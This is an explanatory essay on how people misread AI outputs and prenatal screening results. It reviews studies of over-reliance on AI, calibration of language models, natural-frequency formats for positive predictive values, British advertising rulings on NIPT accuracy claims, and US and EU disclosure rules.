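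Both problems supply every number, but in practice people who get a diagnosis from a system often have only a rough idea of how common the disease is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to this with 46 people in the UK, most of whom had little medical knowledge. Participants read the symptoms of imaginary patients and chose between a common cold, influenza and dengue fever. The instructions described the cold as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. After choosing, participants saw an AI's diagnosis and could change their answer.

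Each participant worked with two AIs. One was trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases, and the other on a collection in which about 90% of the cases were dengue. The researchers selected 60 cases for each AI so that both were right exactly half the time. The two AIs therefore made the same number of mistakes, but of different kinds.

| | Balanced AI | Unbalanced AI |
|---|---|---|
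| Wrong first answers that participants corrected after right advice | 55% | 12% |
| Right first answers that participants kept after wrong advice | 58% | 75% |
| Change in the odds of choosing dengue over a cold after advice | down 21% | up 58% |

Participants resisted the unbalanced AI more often, even when it was right, but it still shifted their answers towards dengue. As they worked through the cases, they also chose dengue more often before seeing its advice. With the balanced AI, they chose dengue less often over time. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that a biased AI can worsen people's neglect of base rates and a balanced one can reduce it.

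The first part of that conclusion is more convincing than the second. The balanced AI had learned that dengue is as common as a cold, but the instructions described a world where it is extremely rare, so in that world this AI would also diagnose far too much dengue. Someone who remembered that dengue was rare would reject a diagnosis of it, so the 12% figure may partly reflect good use of the base rate.

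It is also hard to tell how much participants neglected base rates to begin with. Before any advice, they chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold. The researchers count this as little neglect because participants chose dengue less often, but it seems like a lot for symptoms that fit all three diseases. However, participants may have assumed that a quiz about three diseases would include plenty of each, which was true of the artificial cases.

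The study had 46 participants, enough to detect medium-sized effects but possibly too few to detect smaller ones. The researchers added the analysis of change over time after registering their plan, so the drift towards dengue needs confirmation in a new group, preferably with real patients' data.

### Taking average accuracy for the chance that one output is right

Students may also have answered 95% to the lion problem because they took an average for the chance that any single output is right. The algorithm classifies 95% of all the photos correctly, so a student who made this mistake would answer 95% without considering rarity. We can't tell from the answer which mistake a student made, but someone can avoid one and still make the other. For example, a patient who knows that only 24% of the high-risk results in SMART were correct has allowed for the rarity of the 22q11.2 deletion, but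 that average is still too high for her if her ultrasound scan was normal.

Few experiments isolate the mistake of judging a single output by the system's average accuracy, because most give participants either an average accuracy or a score for each case. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) varied both. In it, an AI classified people as deceptive or truthful with varying confidence, and participants did use its average accuracy to judge single outputs. When the AI was very confident that someone was deceptive, participants' ratings differed from the AI's by an average of 40 points if its stated accuracy was low and 26 points if it was high.

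But participants' responses also depended on whether the AI judged someone truthful or deceptive. When it was equally confident that someone was truthful, participants' ratings differed from the AI's by only 23 and 15 points. People seem to demand more evidence for an accusation, whatever the percentage. Participants also moved further from the AI's verdicts of deception as its confidence rose, partly because a more extreme rating leaves more room to move back towards the middle.

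People do not always accept an AI's stated average accuracy, either. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, participants were right only 50% of the time, so they must have rejected many correct answers, unless the AI did much worse than usual on these questions. The more confident participants were before seeing the AI's answer, the less likely they were to accept one that conflicted with their own.

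An average can also be wrong for a user because researchers measured it in circumstances different from the user's. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name possible conditions and decide what to do. Some participants could consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The others could use whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search.

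When given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. In conversations with participants, the models named one in only 66% to 73% of cases, often because people left out symptoms. Participants then failed to pick out many of the correct suggestions, and fewer than 35% of their final answers included a relevant condition, which was worse than the control group. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

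The study did not measure how accurate participants thought the models were. But someone who expected the 95% figure to hold for their own conversation would have been badly overconfident. The models tested are no longer current. Newer ones may ask better questions, but they still depend on what the user tells them.

General warnings, like general accuracy figures, do not identify which outputs are wrong. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment with 500 people, information about the risks of language models lowered participants' trust in the models for health questions but did not make participants more confident about when to rely on them. Those who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust, and they also became no surer of when to use it.

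### Taking fluent or long answers for reliable ones

Most people who use a language model never see a confidence score, so they have to judge its answer from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well they do this. The researchers used GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 for multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o for short trivia questions. Participants did not see the models' internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

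In the first experiment, 122 participants each read 40 questions with a model's answers and its ordinary explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence in two ways. The *calibration gap* is the difference in how closely the participants' estimates and the models' confidence match the models' accuracy. The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones.

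In a second experiment, 179 other participants read explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The "matched" columns below include only the cases where the wording fitted the model's internal confidence. The table gives the ECE for calibration (lower is better) and the AUROC for discrimination (0.5 is chance).

| | Calibration error: model | People, ordinary wording | People, matched wording | Discrimination: model | People, ordinary wording | People, matched wording |
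|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

When people read a model's ordinary explanations, they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' token probabilities contained much more information about whether an answer was right than their explanations conveyed. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the answers.

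The calibration gap is less consistent. It was large for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, whose accuracy people overestimated, but small for GPT-4o mini. It may partly result from how the researchers chose the questions. They included unusually many on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-4o mini was right 63% of the time, compared with 85% in a larger sample. Participants who expected ordinary questions would have overestimated its accuracy for that reason alone. The discrimination gap is less affected because it depends on how people ranked the answers, not on how high their estimates were.

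The second experiment also varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34. The briefest version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. People trusted longer explanations more, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

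Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved people's estimates, but the researchers only simulated this condition. They reused the second experiment's responses and discarded those where the wording did not fit, rather than showing matched explanations to a new group. They also chose the cutoffs between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" to give good results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, people's estimates averaged over all possible cutoffs were still better than with ordinary explanations, so the improvement is probably real but smaller than the table suggests.

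Better estimates did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer was right in 39%. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if a better source is available. These participants had none, but a patient with a doubtful screening result can have a confirmatory test.

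All three models are old, and no one seems to have directly repeated the experiment with current ones. Related studies suggest that the problem has shrunk in some respects. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that GPT-5.4's wording matched the likelihood of an event almost perfectly, scoring 0.96 out of 1, but no model scored above 0.40 for conveying how uncertain an estimate was. Newer models are not always better calibrated, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues found. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), the average confidence of Claude Sonnet 5, the best of eight models on one benchmark, was still 10 percentage points above its accuracy.

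People readily trust language models. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants relied on the model's advice 83% of the time from the first question, before they knew how accurate it was. When they were told after each question whether the advice had been right, they adjusted their reliance to match the model's accuracy. Without this feedback, participants who had been unsure of their own answer switched to the model's 89% of the time, compared with 44% for those who had been confident.

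Factors other than length can also make an answer persuasive. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed lay people answers to medical questions from an online forum, some written by doctors and some by an older language model. Four physicians had rated the model's answers for accuracy. The two kinds were about equally long, but participants found the model's easier to understand. They rated even its inaccurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors', and said they were likely to follow them.

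The evidence on tone is mixed. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, the phrase "I am not sure" strongly reduced people's trust in an answer. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) found that tone made little difference to how 115 people judged chatbot advice on problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Participants thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. People may respond to a plain statement of doubt even if they don't notice a cautious style. But the scenarios in the second study also differed in accuracy and disclaimers, so it can't isolate the effect of tone.

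These participants noticed many errors and trusted inaccurate advice much less than accurate advice, but between 11% and 36% of them accepted each piece of inaccurate advice as accurate. The highest figure was for advice about a headache with visual disturbance, which can be a sign of something serious. The researchers decided which advice was accurate without asking a clinician to check.

More detailed information about uncertainty can also make people rely on an AI more. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with an AI more often but didn't help them find its errors. Marking the uncertainty of the relations between items in the answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches, apparently because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking.

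### Letting the AI's confidence reset one's own

To decide whether to follow an AI, patients and doctors have to judge how much they themselves know. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that seeing an AI's confidence changes this judgement. They asked 270 Americans to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on facts such as age, education and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again, and each time stated how confident they were. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80%. Without its help, participants were right 64% of the time.

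In the second round, participants' confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's. It stayed closer to the AI's level in the third round, when they worked without help. This happened whether the AI advised them, shared the decision with them or made the decision while they watched. Their accuracy did not change, so most of them ended up with a level of confidence that only the AI's performance justified.

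Moving closer to the AI's confidence worsened calibration for the 201 of 270 participants who were overconfident but less confident than the AI, and improved it for the 25 who were even more confident than the AI. In the first round, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident. This link disappeared in the later rounds, so a person's confidence no longer indicated how accurate their predictions were.

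In this experiment, confidence borrowed from the AI seems to have made people follow its advice less. Among participants who used the AI as an adviser, those with worse calibration rejected more of its correct advice and accepted less of its incorrect advice. Their final decisions were also less accurate. People who feel surer of themselves have less reason to change their minds, even when their confidence came from the AI.

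Immediate feedback on each prediction reduced the effect, and participants' confidence in the third round was no longer reliably closer to the AI's than it had been at the start. This is discouraging for irreversible decisions, where feedback is often missing. A patient usually decides about a screening result only once, and if the pregnancy ends without a confirmatory test, her doctor may never learn whether the fetus had the condition.

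The experiment had no group that worked without AI in all three rounds, so practice may explain some of the change. Extreme ratings also tend to become less extreme when people repeat a task. Because the AI's average confidence was always about 80%, the study can't show whether a less confident AI would make people less confident. Li and colleagues describe the task as low-risk, and people may be more careful to keep their own judgement when their health is at stake.

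Other studies found that AI help makes people more confident without making them more accurate. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people labelled news articles before and after seeing an AI's prediction. Their average confidence rose from 5.3 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale, whether or not the AI's label matched the reference label, while their agreement with the reference labels stayed at about 50%. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations of the AI's answers raised participants' confidence but left their accuracy at about 49%.

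### Do clinicians do better?

Clinicians also make these mistakes, as the Harvard results show, but they know things about a case that lay people don't, which gives them a better chance of noticing when an AI is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) used the same two measures of reliance as the dengue experiment. When physicians' first answers were wrong and the language model was right, they switched to its answer 64% of the time. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time. The corresponding rates for lay participants using the balanced AI in the dengue experiment were 55% and 58%. The physicians did somewhat better, but the tasks and AIs were too different for a precise comparison.

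Whether an answer looked well supported also influenced the physicians. They rated whether the sources the model cited supported its answer. If they saw no support, they accepted 34% of its correct advice and resisted 92% of its incorrect advice. If they saw at least one supporting source, they accepted 77% of the correct advice but resisted only 35% of the incorrect advice.

Suppose a physician and the model disagree in 100 cases, and the model is right in 80 of them. The physician would end up with the right answer in about 46 cases without a supporting source and about 69 with one. But with a source, the physician would also give up about 13 correct judgements, up from about 2. If those 13 led to irreversible harm and the other errors did not, the higher overall accuracy might not be worth it.

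The citations may not have caused all of this difference. The physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported an answer, and those who already found it plausible may have been more likely to see support. An experiment that randomly added or removed citations would give stronger evidence.

Wrong AI advice does not always measurably lower clinicians' accuracy. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) asked physicians to diagnose radiology cases with and without AI. On cases the AI got right, 45% of diagnoses were correct without its help and 64% to 69% with it, depending on how the researchers presented the advice. On cases it got wrong, physicians were right about a quarter of the time either way. These cases may have been so hard that wrong advice could not lower accuracy much further. The estimates are also uncertain by about 15 percentage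 points in each direction, enough to hide a substantial drop in accuracy.

The physicians in these studies did not have a patient waiting for the answer. Responsibility for a real patient might make them more careful, but clinical work also brings time pressure and interruptions, which experiments usually leave out.

### Patients who ask chatbots about their own results

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* describes patients who used chatbots to interpret their test results before a clinician explained them. They used the chatbots to understand medical terms, reduce their uncertainty and prepare questions. They compared the answers with what their physicians told them, and did not treat the chatbots as the final authority. These patients were more cautious than participants in many online experiments, perhaps because the stakes were real. But the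 researchers interviewed patients at only one hospital, all of whom had chosen to use chatbots, so the study can't show how common such caution is.

*Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a review of 38 studies, found that lay people rated reports simplified by language models as 87% more understandable than the originals. About 1 in 100 of the simplified reports contained a clinically significant error. A patient who reads only the simplified version has no obvious way to notice such an error, and the clear wording may make it more convincing.

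Patients can feel that they understand a report without understanding it correctly. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, 26% of patients felt confident that they understood the original reports and 98% felt confident that they understood the summaries, but radiologists thought that only 83% of the summaries represented the original findings "extremely" or "very" well. In *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal*, 131 adults tried an assistant that explains test results. They found it easy to use, and 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. Neither result shows whether patients could judge how likely a finding was to be wrong, which is what someone with a positive screening result most needs to know.

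Patients may also overestimate how much a chatbot's agreement with their doctor proves. Participants in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* often treated such agreement as independent confirmation of the diagnosis, and agreement was associated with greater trust in their physicians. Disagreement was uncommon, and participants rarely sided with the AI when it occurred. Most asked for clarification, reconsidered the AI's answer after hearing the doctor's explanation, or saw another physician.

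When a doctor and a chatbot disagree, preferring the doctor is usually sensible, but when they agree, the chatbot's answer may not be independent of the doctor's. If a patient types in the doctor's diagnosis or pastes in the laboratory report, the chatbot relies on that information and can repeat any mistake in it. A woman who gives a chatbot a report saying "trisomy 18 detected" may get a fluent explanation of trisomy 18, but the explanation adds no evidence that her fetus has it.

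## Does disclosing base rates and predictive values help?

Patients who mistake a 99% detection rate for their own chance of carrying an affected fetus are missing the base rate and the false-positive rate, which they need to calculate that chance. If a laboratory prints those numbers and leaves the calculation to patients, most people get it wrong, even in the easiest format psychologists have found. The laboratory can instead calculate and print the positive predictive value (PPV). This is much easier for patients, but a PPV is correct only for a particular group of women, and an individual patient may not resemble that group.

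### One result in six forms

In the SMART study of screening for the 22q11.2 deletion, 9 of the 38 high-risk results were correct. A laboratory could truthfully describe the test's performance in at least six ways.

| Form | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | "This test is 99.8% accurate." |
| Sensitivity | "This test detects 75% of cases." |
| PPV as a percentage | "24% of high-risk results are correct." |
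| Natural frequencies | "Of 18,014 pregnancies, 12 had the deletion, and the test flagged 9 of them. It also flagged 29 of the 18,002 without it." |
| Icon array | A picture of 38 small figures, one for each high-risk result, with 9 coloured in |
| Words | "High risk" |

A woman who mistook the test's sensitivity for its positive predictive value would think the deletion three times as likely as it is. If she is told only that her result is "high risk", she has to guess the probability herself. Natera's laboratory used the term for any risk of at least 1 in 100, and the women who received that result had an average chance of about 1 in 4, but a frightened patient may think the deletion is almost certain.

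It is easy to quote a percentage without its denominator. That is how a summary of the *New York Times* analysis came to report a "false-positive rate" of 93%, when 93% was the share of positive results that were wrong. Counts include the denominator, and they also show when the evidence is limited. "9 of 38" is obviously a small sample, whereas "24%" could come from thousands of results.

### Why counts make the arithmetic easier

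*Natural frequencies* are risks given as counts from one group of people. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, explained their advantage with a problem about breast cancer screening. In the usual version, the probability of cancer is 1%, a woman with cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance. The probability of cancer after a positive result is then:

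(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 7.8%

In the version with counts, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also test positive. The calculation is now 8 / (8 + 95), which gives the same answer. It doesn't need a separate step for the base rate, because the 8 and the 95 already reflect how many women have cancer.

Writing "80% of women with cancer" instead of "an 80% chance" doesn't have this effect, because the percentages still refer to groups of different sizes and the reader still needs the whole formula. The same is true when a laboratory prints "the test flags 75% of affected pregnancies and 0.16% of unaffected ones."

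Giving readers fewer numbers can also help. A report could say only that 38 of 18,014 women had a high-risk result and that 9 of the 18,014 had both a high-risk result and an affected fetus, instead of giving the base rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage predicted that shortening a problem this way would help people working with probabilities but make little difference to people working with counts, whose calculation is already easy.

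In experiments, students solved 16% of problems correctly when the information was given as probabilities and 46% when it was given as natural frequencies. An answer counted as correct only if it was exact or rounded to a full percentage point, and the student's written working showed a valid method.

Later studies found similar gains among people with medical training. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) tested physicians on four diagnostic problems, and *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (2015) tested medical students on four. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs published a meta-analysis of the field in 2017. They had presented an earlier version, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (2016), at a conference. That version combined 90 effects from 30 papers. The table gives the share of correct answers in each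 case.

| | Probabilities | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Students (1995) | 16% | 46% |
| Physicians (1999) | 10% | 46% |
| Medical students (2015) | 7% | 45% |
| Meta-analysis (2017) | 4% | 24% |

The format helps, but how much depends on the problem. Medical students' success rate rose from 1% to 59% on the problem where the format helped most, and by about 30 percentage points on the other three. Some of those three involved two or three test results, so the format also helps when a doctor has to combine findings, such as those from a blood test and an ultrasound scan.

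The meta-analysis gives the best estimate of how many people still fail, about three in four. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, examined people's written working to find out why. Many participants had converted the counts back into probabilities and then got lost in the harder calculation. Weber and colleagues attribute this to schooling, because German textbooks teach probabilities as the proper method and use counts less and less as students advance. Some people may also suspect that counting isn't real mathematics.

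Natural frequencies seem to be most useful to people who are comfortable with numbers, so they may be least useful to patients who struggle with numbers and need the most help.

Pictures can also help. Weber and colleagues list icon arrays and tree diagrams among the visual aids that have improved people's answers, although at least one study found no benefit. McDowell and Jacobs found that the advantage of natural frequencies over probabilities shrank when both came with a picture. The most likely reason is that a picture helps some of the people who would otherwise struggle with probabilities.

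Rare conditions, however, are hard to show in an icon array. An array of everyone in SMART would need 18,014 figures, and a reader would struggle to find the 12 affected pregnancies among them. An array of the 38 high-risk results fits on a page and shows the patient how often such a result is correct, but it doesn't show how rare the deletion is.

### Does a clearer report change decisions?

These experiments asked people to calculate a PPV from other figures. A patient whose report already states that 9 of 38 high-risk results were correct doesn't have to calculate anything, so the 76% failure rate probably greatly overstates how many patients would misunderstand such a report. But the experiments don't show how patients would act on the number once they understood it, because participants had no decision to make.

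No published trial seems to have given women the same positive NIPT result in different formats and recorded what they did next. The closest evidence is a 2014 trial by Miriam Kuppermann and colleagues, which tested a decision aid for prenatal testing on about 700 pregnant women in the San Francisco area. Half of the women were offered any test for free and used an interactive computer guide that explained the tests and helped them think about what mattered to them. The other half received their usual care.

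The guide improved knowledge only a little, from 8.6 to 9.4 on a 15-point scale. Among women who used it, 59% correctly estimated their own chance of carrying a fetus with Down syndrome, compared with 46% of women in usual care. Invasive testing was less common among women who used the guide (5.9%, compared with 12.3% in usual care), even though cost was no obstacle for the guide group. Women who are better informed can therefore make quite different decisions, but the trial can't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of thinking about one's values.

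Those women used the guide before any screening. Someone who already has a positive result and is thinking of ending the pregnancy needs the opposite change, towards having the invasive test. It is unknown whether a printed PPV would have that effect. It seems likely for a woman who believes her result is 99% certain, because learning that the figure is 24% gives her a reason to confirm the result. For a woman who would rather avoid a needle, a PPV of 92% might discourage testing.

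Surveys suggest that patients lack this information when they need it. In the Dutch study *Patient experience with non-invasive prenatal testing (NIPT) as a primary screen*, a sizable minority of the 46 people with positive results felt they had not received enough information to understand what the result implied. The same paper cites an Australian survey in which 94% of people who had NIPT said they had adequate information, but only 66% felt sufficiently informed about the consequences of a high-risk result. These results reflect how informed patients felt, so they don't show how many knew the correct probabilities.

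### Which base rate belongs on the report?

PPV depends on the patient's age, family history and ultrasound findings, which has given laboratories a serious reason to leave it off their reports. In *Noninvasive prenatal testing in the general obstetric population*, Taneja, Snyder and colleagues (2016) reviewed 86,658 cases from their employer, Illumina, which makes sequencing machines and tests. Among 728 positive results with a known outcome, 83.5% were correct, but the share for individual chromosomes ranged from 50.0% to 92.8%. Because a single average would mislead many patients, they compromised by drawing up a chart for counsellors that gives PPV by the mother's age.

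A *PPV calculator* automates such a chart by applying Bayes' rule to the base rate, sensitivity and specificity. Typically the user picks a condition and enters the woman's age, and the calculator looks up the matching base rate. The table gives the results for a test with 99% sensitivity, at base rates close to those for Down syndrome at ages 25, 35 and 40.

| Base rate | PPV if specificity is 99.9% | PPV if specificity is 99.95% |
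|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,200 (age 25) | 45% | 62% |
| 1 in 350 (age 35) | 74% | 85% |
| 1 in 100 (age 40) | 91% | 95% |

The lowest figure is close to one in *Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing* by Lloyd, who writes for a British charity concerned with Down syndrome. Lloyd links to an online calculator and puts the PPV for women in their 20s at "as low as 46%".

An advertisement could describe both tests as having a false-positive rate of no more than 0.1%, but the right-hand column shows that their PPVs for a 25-year-old differ by 17 percentage points. This is a weakness of calculators, because one that prints "45%" doesn't show that the true figure might be 62%.

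A PPV based on age also leaves out much of what a doctor knows. In Hebei, the PPV for trisomy 18 was 56% overall but only 15% after a normal ultrasound. The laboratory usually has the blood sample and the woman's age, and her doctor has the scan, so neither may have everything needed to calculate her PPV.

Family history can change the base rate even more, but entering the new rate in a calculator can give a badly wrong answer. A woman who has the 22q11.2 deletion herself has a 1 in 2 chance of passing it on. If she entered that base rate along with SMART's sensitivity and specificity, the calculator would show a PPV of 99.8%. But her own DNA can produce a positive result whether or not the fetus inherited the deletion, so the chance that the fetus has it may still be about 1 in 2 after a positive result. Changing the base rate corrects the PPV only if the test works as well for her as for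 the women in the study.

A laboratory could also use the Z-score, which measures how unusual the DNA count is, to give each woman a more specific predictive value. *Improved positive predictive value of non-invasive prenatal testing* (2026) studied 303 pregnancies, of which 43 had a positive result. Of those results, 24 were correct, a PPV of 56%. The correct positives had an average Z-score of 28.6, and none was below 8.2, while the false positives averaged 4.7. A reported PPV of 56% would therefore have been too high for a woman with a score of 4 and too low for one with a score of 30.

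The study is too small to base rules on. In the much larger Hebei sample, a quarter of positive Down syndrome results with scores between 3 and 4 were correct. A mother's own extra chromosome can also cause a false positive with a very high score. The 56% applies to an unusual group, since 14% of the women tested positive, far more than in ordinary screening.

A sensible report would give the PPV for the narrowest group the laboratory has good data on, name that group, and list the findings that would raise or lower the chance that the result is correct. For the 22q11.2 deletion, it might read: "In a study of general screening, 9 of 38 high-risk results were correct. A heart defect on your scan would make your result more likely to be correct." This is longer than a percentage, but the doctor can see from it what to look for next.

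### The British advertising rulings

British private clinics have sold NIPT since 2012 for around £500, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Care Quality Commission to regulate private providers of non-invasive prenatal testing* (2019). The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the UK's advertising regulator, investigated three of these clinics' websites as they appeared in April 2019.

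| Clinic | Claim | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The Birth Company | A detection rate of more than 99% for Down syndrome | PPV varies between patients, but the detection rate applies to all |
| My Baby Company | The test identifies three syndromes "in over 99% of cases" | An online leaflet gave PPVs of 59% to 99% |
| Ultrasound Direct | "Accuracy in Detecting Down's Syndrome" of ">99%" | The test had found 107 of 108 cases |

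The ASA ruled against all three. It accepted that detection rates are useful to clinicians, but judged that consumers would mistake them for the chance that a fetus with a positive result had the condition. A systematic review of 41 studies had put that chance, the PPV, at 82% for Down syndrome, 37% for Edwards syndrome and 49% for Patau syndrome in the general population. ASA's *Non-Invasive Prenatal Testing (NIPT)*, a commentary on the rulings, points out that the advertised figures were accurate and that true statistics can still mislead.

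All three websites also told patients that an invasive test should confirm a positive result. The regulator still faulted them because it thought the prominent 99% would shape what people believed, whatever the advice further down the page. Stacie Chapman's experience in 2013 fits that view, since her doctor offered her further testing in the same phone call as the 99% figure.

The Birth Company's defence has some force, because sensitivity varies less from patient to patient than PPV, so a clinic can quote one figure to everybody. But as Lloyd points out, sensitivity is what a clinician wants to know, while the patient wants to know whether her own result will be right.

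The company also made a more serious error on its website, where it said that a high-risk result "gives a risk of greater than 99%". This claim was about the individual positive result, so even readers who understood it correctly would be misled. The company told the ASA that its test's PPV was 80.9%, which makes the 99% figure, in AI terms, an overconfident score.

My Baby Company disclosed PPVs, but the ASA did not accept them as evidence because they came from a study of women who already had a high chance of carrying an affected fetus. The PPVs for women in general would probably be lower. Disclosing a PPV can therefore mislead patients if it comes from a group whose risk differs from theirs.

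The case against Ultrasound Direct included a second complaint, about the phrase "30 minute diagnostic appointment". The clinic said that "diagnostic" referred to the ultrasound scan that came with the blood test. The ASA ruled that consumers would expect the appointment to show for certain whether the fetus had Down syndrome. The clinic had already offered to change the wording and to add the 82% figure.

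### The enforcement notice and what followed

Lloyd dates the rulings to December 2019. Early in 2020 the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), which writes the rules that the ASA enforces, wrote to the rest of the industry. CAP's *Enforcement Notice* told clinics not to call NIPT "diagnostic" and not to quote a detection rate unless they put a robust PPV next to it and explained both figures. Clinics had until 17 February 2020 to comply. ASA's *Enforcing the rules for ads on prenatal testing* warned that it might refer advertisers unwilling to comply to Trading Standards, which enforces consumer law, or to a professional regulator.

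The notice required any clinic quoting its own PPV to base it on women representative of the general population. Clinics without such data could quote the review's figures of 82%, 37% and 49%, preferably with a note that these describe NIPT in general and not their own test.

The approved figures are a large improvement on 99%, but they are still averages. A 25-year-old woman who reads "82%" may have a true chance of about 45%. The 49% for Patau syndrome (trisomy 13) looks high compared with the 5%, 11% and 18% that three Chinese hospitals found, though those hospitals had few cases.

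The best evidence on compliance is discouraging. *The rise of direct-to-consumer testing*, Wilkinson's October 2022 investigation for the medical journal *BMJ*, found that My Baby Company was still advertising an accuracy rate above 99% for all its NIPT tests. The company was one of the three that the ASA had ruled against, and the deadline had passed more than two and a half years earlier. When the *BMJ* complained, the ASA called the claim a "clear problem" and passed it to its compliance team. The company did not reply to the journal.

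Wilkinson also found a company, MeCheck, claiming that the NIPT it sold had a detection rate "very similar" to that of invasive diagnosis. MeCheck withdrew the tests after the journal contacted it. These two cases show that the notice had not stopped violations, though they are too few to show how common violations were.

The system depends heavily on complaints. An ASA spokesperson told Wilkinson that it had received just under 250 complaints about health screening advertisements of all kinds and had acted on 52. Nine led to formal investigations and four to rulings against the advertiser. A search of the ASA website for NIPT finds no rulings beyond the original three. Since the ASA settles most cases informally, the lack of further rulings is little indication of whether clinics were complying. Misleading claims persist in the wider market, and researchers quoted in Euronews' *Consumer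 screening tests make baseless health claims, UK study finds* (2026) consider easy access to dubious tests a "patient safety issue".

Official approval of a clinic doesn't guarantee good information. *Comprehensiveness, quality, and readability of non-invasive prenatal testing information* (Kohari, Okuhara and Shirabe, 2026) assessed the websites of 37 Japanese institutions that offer NIPT, some of them certified under a national system. The certified institutions' sites averaged 7.36 out of 20 for completeness. They averaged 42.6 out of 80 on a standard scale for the quality of health information, which counts as "fair", but nearly half rated "poor" or "very poor".

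### Who has to disclose what?

In the United States, most NIPTs are *laboratory-developed tests*, which a laboratory designs and runs itself instead of buying as a kit. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long claimed authority over such tests but chosen not to review them before sale, according to *FDA warns that some prenatal screening tests can generate false results* (Eglovitch, 2022). In 2024, the agency issued a rule that would have phased out this exemption over four years. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in March 2025, holding that the law on medical devices doesn't cover these tests, and the FDA formally withdrew it that September. The agency can still publish warnings like the one in 2022, but laboratories don't have to show it a test's PPV before selling the test.

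Federal rules still require laboratories to establish how well a test measures what it is meant to measure, and to monitor quality at every stage of testing. *Quality Assurance of Non-Invasive Prenatal Screening (NIPS) for Fetal Aneuploidy* (2019) proposes PPV as a measure for that monitoring. This would be useful because a falling PPV could reveal a fault in the laboratory, but a laboratory can monitor PPV without reporting it to patients.

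Separate American rules cover software that advises clinicians. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some of this software from device regulation if a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption doesn't extend to software that analyses medical images or signals from diagnostic devices, or to software that advises patients. FDA guidance recommends that developers describe their data and validation results, but doesn't specify that they should report PPV. A 2024 rule from the federal health department required developers of certified health-record software to supply information about the validity of the predictive tools they include. In December 2025, the department proposed dropping that requirement.

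The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to state in the instructions how accurate the system is and by which measures. Where appropriate, they must also describe how well it performs for the groups it is intended to be used on. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that select job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The instructions go to the hospital or laboratory, not to the patient, and the Act doesn't prescribe a measure, so a provider could report high sensitivity and specificity without giving the base rate.

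The EU's regulation on diagnostic tests is more specific. It lists PPV among the performance figures that manufacturers should give in the instructions where relevant, and it defines PPV for a given population. But that population may differ from the laboratory's own patients.

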